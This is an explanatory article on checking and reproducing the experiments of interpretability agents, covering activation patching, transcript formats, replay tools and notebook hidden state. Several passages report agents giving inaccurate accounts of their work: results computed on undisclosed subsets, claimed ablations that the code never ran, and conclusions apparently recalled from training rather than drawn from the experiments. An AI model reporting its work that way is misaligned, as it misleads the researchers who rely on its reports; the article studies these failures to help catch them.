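# Reproducing the experiments of interpretability agents from logs, notebooks and saved intervention code

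## What interpretability agents do and what it means to reproduce their work

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next piece of a text. Its behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure adjusted automatically. People can't tell what the weights do just by reading them. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computations they carry out. Most of its experiments are short programs. A researcher runs the model on a chosen sentence, records or alters some of the intermediate numbers, and looks at what happens to the prediction.

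Researchers have recently begun to hand interpretability work to language models. An interpretability agent is a language model with tools, usually including a way to run code, that designs experiments on the internals of another model, runs them and writes up its conclusions. The model it studies, called the target model, can be unrelated to the model that drives the agent and is often far smaller. In the conference talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tan (2025) argued that the bottleneck had already moved from running such experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that run them.

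Reproducing an agent's work is one way to decide whether to trust it. Reproduction can mean several different things, from rereading a log to redoing the whole investigation, and a finding can pass one of these checks and fail another.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer, a network design in which text passes through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits its input into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). Each token becomes a long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers. The running total at one token's position is the residual stream. The numbers the model computes for a particular input are its activations. Unlike the model's weights, they change from one input to the next.

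Two kinds of component add information to the stream. An attention head carries information from one position to another. At the last word of a sentence, for example, a head gives that word and each earlier word a weight, with the weights adding up to one. It then adds a processed blend of what the stream held at those words, mixed according to the weights, to the stream at the last word. A head can't draw on later positions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately and transforms the information already there. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied model, has twelve layers with twelve heads each. Researchers name a head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so head 9.9 is the tenth head in the tenth layer.

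If x is the stream entering one of GPT-2 small's attention layers, the stream leaving it is x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h₁₂(x), where each h is the output of one head. Because these outputs are added together, an experimenter can easily delete one, or swap it for another, and leave the other eleven alone. After the last layer, the model turns the final list of numbers into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

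### Circuits, ablation and patching

GPT-2 small continues the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", as a competent reader would. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) seeks to explain how. It measures success by the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the wrong one. The average over 100,000 sentences of this type was 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

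Their explanation is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and the connections between them that accounts for a particular behaviour. Some of the circuit's 26 attention heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. A third group, the name mover heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the end of the sentence, raising its logit there. To test this explanation, Wang and colleagues switched off every head outside the circuit and found that the remaining heads kept 87% of the logit difference.

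Ablation means switching a component off. The crude method sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, and instead replaced each output with its average over a set of similar sentences containing unrelated names.

Activation patching is more selective than ablation. It replaces a component's output on one prompt with the same component's output on a different prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". The activations there encode, among other facts, that the text is English, that it concerns a landmark, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these facts damages the prediction. Patching in activations from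 "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, so an effect on the answer points to components that deal with the landmark. The procedure runs the model once on the source prompt to save the activations and once on the destination prompt for comparison. It then runs the destination prompt again with the saved activation written over the original.

The direction of a patch affects what the experiment tests. Suppose an experimenter has a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the original was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda show that the two tests can give different results. If two heads each do the same job, corrupting one changes nothing because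 the other still works, yet restoring either one alone brings the behaviour back. If the job needs both heads, corrupting either one removes the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. So "the agent patched head 9.9 and saw no effect" is an incomplete description of an experiment without both prompts, the direction, the token position, and the quantity measured. Finer variants include path patching, which *MURANO* (2026), a toolkit for building interpretability experiments, defines as an intervention on the information passing from one chosen component to another.

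### The agent's loop

Interpretability agents mostly work in a cycle. The agent proposes a few hypotheses about a component, designs an experiment for which they predict different outcomes, runs it, and revises the hypotheses based on the result. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a typical example, InterpAgent, which studies features, directions in the activations that seem to correspond to a concept. For each hypothesis about what activates a feature, InterpAgent writes twelve sentences that should activate the feature and twelve matched sentences that should not, and runs them all through the target model. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics and rewrites it where the scores are weakest.

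With two of the stronger models as drivers, a revised hypothesis beat the first guess for about 80% of features. That figure deserves some caution, since the same seven metrics guided the revisions and judged the outcome. Other evidence on how much agents gain from looking inside a model is mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes agents that study only the target model's answers to prompts, and reports that current mechanistic tools have not given agents a clear advantage. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) is a set of twenty tasks in which agents search a ready-made catalogue of features for the one that best matches a concept. No driving model did best on every measure. One ranked features best by activation, another found the most selective features, and a third found those that best steered the target model's output.

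A single run shows the loop better than the averages do. The run below and its numbers are invented, but its tools and the order of its steps follow the circuit-analysis agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026). That agent made about fourteen tool calls for each component.

A researcher asks the agent what head 9.9 of GPT-2 small does when the model completes sentences about giving. The researcher supplies twenty sentences like the one about Mary and John and marks the last word of each as the position to study. The agent has one tool that returns a head's attention shares and another that does patching.

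The agent first looks at attention and finds that, in all twenty sentences, head 9.9 gives about 0.8 of its attention from the last word to the first name. Its first hypothesis is therefore that the head copies whichever name comes first. But the first name is also the only name that appears just once in each sentence, so the data fit equally well with a second hypothesis, that the head copies the name that isn't repeated.

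To tell the two explanations apart, the agent writes a new sentence with the names the other way round: "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to". The head's output should carry "Tom" if it copies first names, or "Anna" if it copies unrepeated names. The agent then makes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments. The arguments are the new sentence as source, the Mary and John sentence as destination, the head, the two token positions and the names to watch. The tool runs the three passes and returns a few lines of numbers. With the patch in place, the logit of "Anna" rises by 1.9 and that of "Tom" by 0.1, while the gap between "Mary" and "John" shrinks from 3.5 to 2.3.

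The first hypothesis has been ruled out. The agent writes a short loop to repeat the patch across the dataset, then reports the result: "Head 9.9 copies the unrepeated name to the end of the sentence. Patching it lowers the logit difference by 1.2 on average across the dataset." The report omits that the loop covered only the first ten sentences. The agent had shortened the list for a quick trial and never restored it.

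A well-kept run leaves a folder containing the researcher's prompts to the agent, a notebook or scripts with the code, the twenty sentences and those the agent added, a file listing the software versions and the exact copy of the target model, and the report. The folder also holds a transcript, which is the complete record, in time order, of the agent's messages, its tool calls and their results. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar package as a standard, consisting of a plan that states the goal and intended method, the code and data, a walkthrough of the code, the report and, for agents, the prompts. Many agents now save much of this as they go. InterpAgent logs every prompt, metric and intervention outcome, and Goodfire, which published *You and Your Research Agent*, has released a tool that lets agents work directly in notebooks.

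### Why the report is not enough

Nobody could find the missing ten sentences by reading the invented report, because it is fluent and includes a number that did come from an experiment.

Bai and colleagues found a real agent making almost the same mistake. The agent was studying how GPT-2 completes acronyms, and it reported that its circuit scored 0.66 on a correlation metric. Its code had computed the score on only the first twenty examples, which its account didn't mention. A second agent followed the stated instructions, used the full dataset and got 0.72, with a similar discrepancy in all three of its attempts. The human judges who examined the same work missed the problem. The full-dataset score was higher than the reported one, so the first agent was evidently not inflating its result.

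In a worse case from the same study, an agent repeating the work on the Mary and John task concluded that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The circuit it had tested, run with everything else switched off, kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent was repeating a published conclusion it had absorbed in training. This is a reasonable suspicion, because when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about this circuit, with no experiments and no web access, it listed the heads and their roles. An agent with this knowledge could write a correct report without basing its conclusions on the experiments it describes.

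Tan mentions agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code contained none, and a supposed validation step that only checked whether a component was on the agent's own list. It is harder to say how often such problems occur. Bai and colleagues examined thirty pieces of research, twenty by agents and ten by people, and judged the conclusions insufficiently justified in 23.3% of them. The sample is small and comes from one research group, but the rate is far too high for anyone to accept such reports on the basis of their text alone.

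Interpretability also offers an unusually good remedy, because its experiments can be rerun on the same model. A psychologist who doubts a colleague's result has to recruit new participants, who will differ from the old ones. Someone who doubts the claim about head 9.9 needs GPT-2's weights, the code and a computer, and the weights will be identical to those in the original experiment. The claim is also causal and specific, since it gives the approximate drop in a particular logit when a particular activation is changed in a set way. Tan calls mechanistic interpretability a "dream problem" for research agents for these reasons, which also make the experiments easy for a sceptic to rerun.

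When a company keeps a model's weights private, only its own staff and people it gives access to can repeat an experiment on the model's internals, and the largest open models need hardware that few people own. Access to the agent often matters less. Once the agent has written its patching code, anyone who can run the target model can run that code without the agent, even if the model that drove the agent is proprietary, expensive or no longer sold.

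### Four ways to reproduce a run

Tan's definition of reproducibility covers both rerunning an agent's code and writing parts of it again. These need to be separated because the invented run would pass if its code were rerun but fail if parts of the code were written again.

Playback means stepping through the run using its recorded outputs, without recomputing anything. The invented run passes because a checker can open the transcript, find the tool result with the 1.2 in it, and confirm that the report quotes it correctly.

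Re-execution means running the recorded code again and comparing the new numbers with the old ones. The same program can give very slightly different results on different machines, so the checker has to set a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement. The saved loop processes the same ten sentences and returns 1.2 again, so the run passes this check too. "Replaying a run" usually means playback and re-execution together.

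Reimplementation means writing the experiment again from the plan and the description of the method, without seeing the reported results. The results are withheld because a person or agent who knows the expected number may keep adjusting the experiment until it appears. Bai and colleagues similarly hid the report from their replicating agent to stop it from making up a match. Whoever reimplements the experiment here reads "across the dataset", uses all twenty sentences and gets, say, 0.8, which reveals the error.

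An agent rerun means giving the agent the same task again and letting it choose its own experiments. This time it might never patch anything across the dataset. It could conclude that "head 9.9 promotes the recipient's name", which agrees in substance with the first conclusion, without producing a number to compare with the 1.2.

| Way | What agreement shows | What disagreement could mean | What it needs from the record |
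|---|---|---|---|
| Playback | The report matches what the tools returned during the run | The agent misquoted or invented a result, or the log has gaps | A complete transcript, with every tool result |
| Re-execution | The saved code and data yield the recorded numbers | Missing files, different software or hardware, unrecorded randomness, or a number that never came from this code | Code for the experiments and interventions, data, the exact target model, software versions, recorded outputs |
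| Reimplementation | The result does not hang on one piece of code, and the description is complete enough to work from | An unstated choice, a bug in either version, or an effect that depends on small details | Plan, description of the method, data or the rule for generating it, the target model; the results stay hidden until the end |
| Agent rerun | The agent reaches the conclusion by more than one route, or its driving model knew the answer beforehand | Chance variation in the agent, a vague task, two valid descriptions of one thing, or a weak original finding | Task and system prompts, tools, the driving model and its settings, the target model |

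The methods in the table get stronger from top to bottom only in some respects. Reimplementation catches errors that re-execution repeats. In the acronym case, rerunning the agent's own code unchanged would presumably have produced 0.66 every time. But an agent rerun can support a finding whose original code does not even start, and when the driving model has read the relevant paper, ten reruns may agree only because the model recalled the same result each time. Playback, the least demanding method, catches an agent that ran one experiment and reported another, which none of the other methods is designed to do.

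Disagreement is also harder to interpret further down the table. When playback fails, someone can point to the line where the report and transcript differ. When a reimplementation fails, the fault may be in either program or in the description. When an agent rerun gives a different result, there may be no fault, since two sound investigations of the same head can describe it at different levels of detail.

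### When the number repeats and the conclusion is wrong

Reproducing an agent's number exactly doesn't show that the agent interpreted it correctly. For example, Wang and colleagues identified the three name mover heads as the ones that put the right name into the output. They expected the model to fail when they knocked out all three at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5%.

An agent that ran only this experiment might report that the name mover heads contribute almost nothing. That conclusion would be false, even though playback would confirm the 5%, re-execution would return it every time, and a careful stranger's reimplementation would very likely return it too. In the undisturbed model, the name movers attend mainly to the right name and copy it. When they are removed, other heads, which Wang and colleagues named backup name movers, take over the job. Heimersheim and Nanda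 advise thinking of this as an "or" arrangement, in which either set of heads is enough, so removing one set makes it look less important than it is. Repeating the experiment would never have revealed the backups. Wang and colleagues found them through a different experiment, which traced which heads fed the output after the knockout.

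## Recording a run so that its tool calls can be replayed

Playback and re-execution can use only what was recorded during the run. In the invented run, a checker could trace the average drop of 1.2 to ten sentences because the transcript included the loop as well as its result.

A program called a harness runs the agent. It sends the driving model a request containing the instructions, the available tools and the conversation so far. The model returns text and often a tool call. The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends the updated request. The driving model has no memory between requests, so its next step depends only on the request, its weights and chance. A transcript is complete if someone can use it to rebuild every request and carry out every tool call again.

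### What a complete transcript contains

Each request begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions for the model. A checker needs the prompt to see whether the agent was told what to look for. Finding name mover heads, for example, is a less significant result if the prompt mentioned them. The tool definitions give each tool's name, purpose and arguments, so they show which experiments the agent could have run. The record should also include the tools' source code, because a function called patch_head could match its definition and still overwrite the wrong position.

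The transcript should also give the driving model's name and version and its sampling settings, such as the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. A bare model name can point to different weights a few months later, so a dated name like claude-sonnet-4-20250514 is better. These details aren't needed to replay the tool calls, which doesn't involve the driving model, but they are needed to run the agent again.

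The record of each tool call needs the full arguments, the complete result, any error and the time. Errors often explain odd choices. For example, an agent might have halved its dataset because it ran out of memory, and the error message may be the only record of the reason. Failed attempts also show how many experiments came before a success. Hermes Agent, made by Nous Research, saves completed and failed conversations in separate files, so anyone who shares only the completed ones hides the failures, perhaps unintentionally. Times help a checker order the calls when several ran at once.

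The transcript has to include every change to a file, because a checker can't tell what a command such as "python patch.py" did without knowing what patch.py contained when it ran. If the agent edited the script between two runs, the same command ran two different experiments. Agents can also start subagents to do part of the job, and the main transcript may contain only a subagent's closing message. If the subagent did the patching, a checker who has only the main transcript will find the result but no record of how the experiment was run.

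A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when the conversation in a long run grows too long, the harness replaces the early part with a summary, a step known as compaction. The transcript should keep the original conversation, the summary and the point where the replacement happened. If the invented agent noted early on that it had shortened the list for a trial, and the summary left that out, the agent wrote its report without seeing the note. A reader would need both the original conversation and the summary to tell that the agent had forgotten the change.

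### One patching call, field by field

The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF) is a common layout for agent transcripts from Harbor, a framework for running and evaluating agents. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* illustrates the format with an agent looking up a share price. The table below adapts that example to the invented agent's patch from the Tom and Anna sentence.

| Field | Invented value | Use to a checker |
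|---|---|---|
| step_id | 6 | Puts the step in order; a gap in the numbering means a missing step |
| timestamp | 2026-10-05T14:02:11Z | Places the call before or after other events, such as file edits |
| source | agent | Separates the agent's steps from the researcher's |
| model_name | The driving model's dated name | Identifies the model that chose this experiment |
| message | "Swapping the names will separate the two hypotheses." | Gives the stated purpose |
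| tool_call_id | call_6 | Links the call to its result |
| function_name | patch_head | Identifies the tool |
| arguments | Source: "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Tom gave a drink to"; destination: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"; layer 9; head 9; source position 13; destination position 13; names to watch: Mary, John, Tom, Anna | Specifies the experiment |
| source_call_id | call_6 | Confirms which call produced the result |
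| content | Anna +1.9; Tom +0.1; Mary minus John from 3.5 to 2.3 | Gives the numbers for comparison |
| extra | Target model and checksum of its weights; version of the tool's code; package versions; list of tokens | Holds what the format has no place for |

The arguments include everything Heimersheim and Nanda call for in their analysis of patching, but "position 13" is still slightly ambiguous. It is the last word if counting starts from zero, but some libraries insert a start marker before the text, which moves the last word to position 14. Saving the list of tokens resolves the ambiguity.

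The last row matters more in interpretability than in ordinary programming. In ATIF, model_name refers to the model that drives the agent, and the format has no field for the model under study. Unless someone adds that model to the record, a reader cannot tell whether the patch ran on GPT-2 small or a larger model in the same family.

### What the common formats keep

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each session to a file with one entry per line. According to *Claude Code Transcript Format*, a set of third-party notes, each entry has an identifier, a link to the previous entry, the time, the working directory and the software version. Tool results carry an error flag. Notes by lin-guanguo also list file snapshots and compaction markers. Pearce's *Anatomy of a Claude Code session* shows that subagents have their own files, so copying only the main file leaves them out.

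The messages that Anthropic's development kit passes to other programs don't include a request's system prompt, tool definitions or sampling settings. Dreadnode's *AgentLens* (2026) describes a research harness of the same name, built on Claude Code, that captures them with a proxy. The proxy is a program that sits between Claude Code and the model's servers and copies the traffic.

ATIF is more portable, and several agents can produce it. It can record messages, reasoning, tool calls, results, costs, subagents and even the exact tokens the driving model received and produced, but much of this is optional. Go (2026), the project behind the programming language, publishes a version of the format in which the model's name, the tool definitions and the timestamps can all be absent. The format has no dedicated field for temperature, a random seed or a tool error. Harbor's validator checks a file's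 structure, its step numbers and the links between calls and results, so a file can pass and still lack much of what a replay needs. Developers can put missing items in the free-form "extra" field, as NVIDIA's *nat.atif* does for the timing of calls, but other programs may not look for them there.

Letta (2026) describes ATIF as intended for "full-fidelity replay", but Harbor's *Loading Trajectories* claims less. An agent can resume from its own native log without loss, while loading an ATIF file involves a conversion that drops agent-specific details. A more recent Harbor page adds that the conversion may omit system messages and anything that isn't text. For an interpretability agent, that could include the attention plots it based its conclusion on.

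The third format belongs to Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing models. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, each log begins with a header that includes the versions of installed packages, the model settings, any changes to settings during the run, and the commit, which identifies one saved state of the project's code. The header also notes whether the code had uncommitted changes, which is a useful warning, but it doesn't preserve those changes. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event*, the log then records the input, tools, settings and output of each call to the driving model, and the arguments, result, error and times of each tool call.

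| Item | Claude Code session log | ATIF | Inspect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | AgentLens captures them through a proxy | System steps; optional field for tools | In the record of each model call |
| Sampling settings | AgentLens captures them through a proxy | No dedicated field | In the record of each model call |
| Tool errors | Flag on the result | No dedicated field | Dedicated field |
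| File changes | Snapshots | No dedicated field | Writes through the sandbox, cut to 100 lines |
| Subagents | Separate files | Embedded or linked | Agent's name on the tool call |
| Compaction | Markers | Copied steps carry a flag; link to the continuation | Visible in the next model call's input |
| Software versions | Claude Code's version | Agent's version | Package versions and commit |

Of the three, Inspect leaves a researcher the least to add before someone else can rerun the experiments. None of them routinely stores activations. Inspect has a store for data from a run, but its contents must be convertible to JSON, a plain-text format, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*. A large block of activations is better saved in a separate file, with its path and checksum in the log. Transluce provides software that loads ATIF files into Docent, its tool for screening many transcripts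 together.

### Playback from stored responses

The simplest way to play back a run is to open its logs in a viewer. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) introduces Sessionizer, an early-stage viewer for the logs Claude Code has already written.

A harness can also replay a run by using stored responses instead of calling the driving model, and stored results instead of running the tools. *Agent VCR*, a small software project, is advertised as a way to repeat a saved run like this without paying for tokens. Inspect can also reuse stored model responses, though caching is off by default, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*.

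Re-execution runs the tools again but takes the agent's responses from storage, so those responses may not fit the new results. Suppose the patching call now lowers the logit of "Anna" by 0.4 instead of raising it by 1.9. In its next stored message, the agent still rules out the first hypothesis, and the later experiments still follow from that message. A harness that only plays back responses will continue to the end despite the mismatch. The checker therefore has to compare each new result with the recorded one as it arrives and stop at the first serious difference.

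### Branching from a chosen turn

AgentLens is designed to help a checker find out what the agent would have done next if it had continued differently. It works only with Claude models. Its developers built it in MATS, a research training programme, under the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda.

The option that takes the least compute is to send one recorded request again, say ten times, and compare the responses, since no tools run. If the invented agent proposes the Tom and Anna sentence in nine of the ten responses, its choice of experiment was fairly stable at that point.

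A checker can also edit the request before sending it. Dreadnode's *Resampling & Replay* explains how to change the agent's earlier messages, the system prompt or a tool result. Editing a tool result can test whether the agent used its evidence. For example, the checker could change the patching result so that "Tom" rises by 1.9 and "Anna" by 0.1, which would favour the hypothesis that the head copies first names. If the agent still concludes that the head copies unrepeated names, the conclusion probably came from somewhere else, such as a paper in the driving model's training data.

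The other two options let the agent use its tools again. One repeats a whole session from an earlier starting point. The other branches partway through a session. Dreadnode calls this turn-level replay, but the agent makes new choices after the branch, so it is closer to an agent rerun with a recorded beginning. To branch at turn 5, AgentLens cuts the transcript just before the results of turn 4's tool calls. It tracks every file change in a hidden repository, so it can make a separate copy of the files as they stood at that point. Then it supplies the recorded results from turn 4 and lets the agent continue. Several branches can run at once without touching each other's files.

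Dreadnode labels turn-level replay experimental and warns that it can't undo effects outside the working directory, such as network requests. Interpretability work also often depends on a running notebook, which holds in memory its variables, the loaded target model and any changes the agent has made to the model. Restoring the files doesn't restore that memory, so someone has to rerun the setup code before the branch can start from the right state.

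### Monperrus's two criteria

Monperrus, a software engineering researcher, has proposed a strict two-part test of whether a coding agent's transcript can be re-executed. First, a checker applies the recorded file edits to the commit from before the session, and the result must exactly match the files the project saved afterwards. Second, the checker reruns every recorded shell command in the same directory, and each must reproduce the recorded output byte for byte, including error messages.

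His checking program is about 120 lines of Python. It reads the log, pairs each shell command with its recorded output, reruns the command and compares the new output with the recorded one. The edit check needs a copy of the project's repository. In his sample output, which was produced without one, the program reports "no_repo" for the edit criterion but still gives an overall verdict of "True". It's therefore safer to read the two results separately.

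The program tests only shell commands, so it would skip the invented agent's patching call, which went to a dedicated tool. Monperrus also doesn't describe a step that restores the files between commands. If an agent ran patch.py, edited it and ran it again, the replay would need to restore each version before running the matching command. The program runs whatever the log contains, including commands that delete files, so a sensible checker would run it on an isolated copy of the files.

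When a command fails the comparison, its output depended on something that the transcript didn't capture. Monperrus suggests installed packages, network calls, file system contents and random seeds as possible causes, but the failure alone doesn't identify which. If "python patch.py" now gives a drop of 0.8 instead of 1.2, the checker might first compare package versions, then compare the dataset, then check whether the code fixed its random seed.

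Meeting the edit criterion shows only that the edits in the log lead to the saved files. Monperrus also argues that the criterion lets outsiders verify that the agent, and not a human, made the changes, but a person could have written those edits into the log by hand and they would still pass.

### Byte identity and GPU experiments

Monperrus's sample commands print a greeting and the sum of one and one. An activation patching experiment is harder to reproduce exactly. It usually runs on a GPU, a processor that does many calculations in parallel, and the order of additions can vary between runs or machines. Because the computer rounds intermediate results, a different order can change the last digits of the answer.

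Suppose the original run printed a drop of 1.2037452 and the new one prints 1.2037449. The command fails the byte test, although no conclusion about head 9.9 could depend on the difference. If the agent's code had printed one decimal place, both runs would have shown 1.2 and the command would have passed. So whether a command passes depends partly on how many digits the agent printed. Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem, since 1.2499999 and 1.2500001 round to 1.2 and 1.3.

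Monperrus's test includes the error output, where many scripts display a progress bar with the elapsed time. A run that takes 41 seconds instead of 40 would therefore fail the test even if every measurement matched.

Numbers measured on a GPU should be compared within a tolerance, but the experiment's inputs should match byte for byte. These inputs are the prompts, tokens, dataset, code, layer and head numbers, and the target model's weights. A checksum can confirm the match with little compute. One extra space in a prompt may shift the token positions and send the patch to the wrong word.

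### Gaps in the log

The log may lack some of what the driving model wrote. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the provider may return only a summary or an encrypted block. OpenHands, another coding agent, has a separate record type for redacted reasoning. According to Dreadnode, Anthropic attaches a cryptographic signature to each reasoning block, and its server rejects requests that contain an altered block. A checker can therefore send the original reasoning back unchanged but can't remove part of it to test what would have happened. Re-executing the tool calls doesn't require the reasoning.

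Missing results do more damage, and harnesses cause them by cutting long tool outputs to save space. *Silent Tool Truncation* (Pan, 2026) puts the limit at 10 KiB or 256 lines in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at 25,000 tokens by default in Claude Code. A table with one line for each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads would fit within the Codex limit, but the same table for each of twenty sentences would take 2,880 lines, so the agent would draw its conclusion from a fraction of its results.

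A log can also be shorter than what the agent saw. Inspect cuts the input and output of sandbox events to 100 lines, so the sandbox event would omit 44 heads from the table of 144, even if the separate record of the tool call kept the full result. A checker needs to know whether lines were removed before the agent saw the output or only in the log. To help with this, Inspect records how many bytes it removed from a tool's result. It is safest for the experiment's code to write its full output to a file and print only a short extract for the agent.

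Compaction makes it even harder to reconstruct what the agent saw. AgentLens looks for a sudden drop in the number of messages from one request to the next and saves the messages that remain. In sample ATIF files published by Go, the main record links to three short side runs, which write a summary, ask questions and answer them. It then links to the file where the work continues, so someone who receives only the first file is missing the end of the investigation.

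Other changes don't appear in the log. A script may download a dataset that its owner later updates, or a background process may alter a file. Loading a saved conversation into Harbor doesn't restore the files the original run created, so the resumed agent may refer to a patch.py that no longer exists. Logging software can also drop events. UK AISI's release notes list a fix for a bug in which Inspect dropped sandbox events from some tasks while another task was suppressing its own. A missing action in a log is therefore weak evidence that the agent didn't take it, and the record should include the version of the logging software.

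Sharing full logs can also expose secrets. Anthropic warns that Claude Code stores transcripts as unencrypted text, so if a tool reads a file of passwords or a command prints one, the password ends up in the log. AgentLens saves request headers, which normally contain access keys, so researchers should inspect those files before publishing them. Replacing a secret with a labelled placeholder usually does little harm to playback, but if a command printed the secret, its output when rerun will no longer match the log byte for byte.

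Logs can get very large because each request repeats the conversation before it. If each of fourteen calls adds the same amount of text, storing every request in full takes 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 units instead of 14. UK AISI's *Log Files* mentions logs of several gigabytes, and reports that storing repeated messages once, with better compression, shrinks typical agent logs about tenfold. By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that failed. A researcher who wants all of them has to change this setting before the run.

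Claude Code deletes session logs after 30 days by default (Willison, 2025). This default was still in place in July 2026, as tsukuboshi (2026) found in *I investigated the storage location and retention period (cleanupPeriodDays) of Claude Code*. A review of an interpretability paper can easily take longer than 30 days, so the transcript should go into the project's archive on the day the run ends.

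### Why a stated reason is not evidence

The agent's explanations are the easiest part of a transcript to read, so readers can easily trust them too much. The invented agent might have written, "Now I'll repeat the patch on the full dataset," before running its loop, even though the code in the tool call took only the first ten sentences. The driving model generated both the explanation and the code, but the computer ran only the code. The two can differ widely, as when some of Tan's agents claimed ablations they had never programmed.

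The same caution applies to the reasoning a model writes before it acts, even when the provider reveals all of it. A model can leave out a consideration that affected its choice, or write a plausible justification for an experiment it would have run anyway. The reasoning is still useful because a checker can compare the code with what it was supposed to do. For example, if the agent wrote that it would use twenty sentences, the checker can count how many it used.

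Replaying a session on another machine can confirm that the commands give the same output. Monperrus suggests that it can "confirm the agent's reasoning", but it doesn't show whether the agent reached its conclusion because of that output. A more direct way to investigate this is to change the output in a recorded request and see whether the conclusion changes.

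## Making the agent's notebook run again from the top

Replaying tool calls from a transcript shows how an investigation went, but it's a roundabout way to repeat one experiment. A notebook is more convenient because it holds the code, the results and some explanation in one file, and someone checking the work can run it without the agent. But a saved notebook can display a number beneath code that didn't produce it.

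### Cells, the kernel and its memory

A Jupyter notebook is a document made of text cells and code cells. When someone runs a code cell, the notebook application sends the code to the kernel, a separate program that executes it and returns the output, which appears under the cell. The kernel also gives the cell a number, the execution counter. The first cell run after the kernel starts gets 1 and the next gets 2, regardless of their position in the notebook.

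The kernel keeps every variable in memory until someone restarts it, so if one cell loads the target model, all later cells can use it. The notebook file stores the cells, their latest outputs and their execution counters, but not the kernel's memory or the versions of the packages the code used.

A live kernel saves an agent a lot of waiting. Goodfire describes agents that ran a script for several minutes, hit a trivial error just after the model had loaded, and had to start the whole script again. In a notebook, the agent corrects the faulty cell and reruns only that cell. If a target model takes two minutes to load and the agent runs fourteen one-minute experiments, a separate script for each would take 42 minutes of GPU time in total, while a live kernel would take 16.

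The kernel's memory can also make a notebook hard to reproduce, because an agent can run cells in any order, run one twice, or edit or delete one after running it. The kernel then holds values that the visible code doesn't explain, which are called hidden state. *A Large-scale Study about Quality and Reproducibility of Jupyter Notebooks* (Pimentel, Murta and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with three small notebooks. In each, the first cell sets a variable to 0 and the last cell prints it. In one notebook, a middle cell adds 1, but someone ran it twice, so the last cell prints 2. In another, someone changed "add 1" to "add 2" after running the middle cell, so the last cell still prints 1. In the third, someone deleted the middle cell after running it, so the last cell prints 1 even though no remaining code adds anything.

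Rerunning or deleting a cell leaves a gap in the notebook's execution counters. Editing a cell without rerunning it doesn't change the counters, so a notebook numbered in order from 1 can still show output that doesn't match its code.

### A result that no clean run gives

In the invented run on head 9.9, the saved loop included the step that cut the list to ten sentences. Suppose the agent had instead cut the list in a separate cell and later deleted that cell while tidying up.

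| Counter | Code | Output | In the saved file? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load GPT-2 small; define `average_drop`, which patches head 9.9 in each sentence and averages the effect | None | Yes |
| 2 | `sentences = load("sentences.json")` | 20 sentences | Yes |
| 3 | `sentences = sentences[:10]` | None | Deleted |
| 4 | `average_drop(sentences)` | 1.2 | Yes |

The saved notebook loads twenty sentences and, directly below, shows an average drop of 1.2. Every remaining line is correct, but when a checker restarts the kernel and runs every cell from the top, the last cell returns 0.8. The only trace of the problem is the jump in execution numbers from 2 to 4, and deleting a harmless cell, such as one that printed a variable, would leave the same gap.

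An agent's notebook is easier to reproduce than a person's in this case because the agent ran its cells through tool calls, so a complete transcript still contains the deleted cell and shows when it ran. The checker can run all four cells in their original order, get 1.2 again, and see why the two numbers differ.

Sometimes rerunning the affected cell does not fix the problem. *FlowBook* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an air quality notebook in which one cell calibrates the sensor readings by multiplying them by 1.8, and overwrites the originals. The scientist then changes 1.8 to 1.85 and reruns the cell. The readings have now been multiplied by both factors, so they are 3.33 times the raw values, and every new plot repeats the error. An agent would make the same mistake if it twice ran a cell that halves a head's weights. The weights would be a quarter of their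 original size, even though the code in the notebook halves them only once.

FlowBook is an add-on to Jupyter that is meant to prevent this. It records which variables each cell reads and writes, and blocks any cell that overwrites a variable that it or a cell above it has read. It would have blocked cell 3 in the table, which reads `sentences` and then replaces it. The agent would have had to give the short list its own name, say `trial`, and use that name in the last cell. If the agent had then deleted the cell that created `trial`, FlowBook would have marked the 1.2 as out of date.

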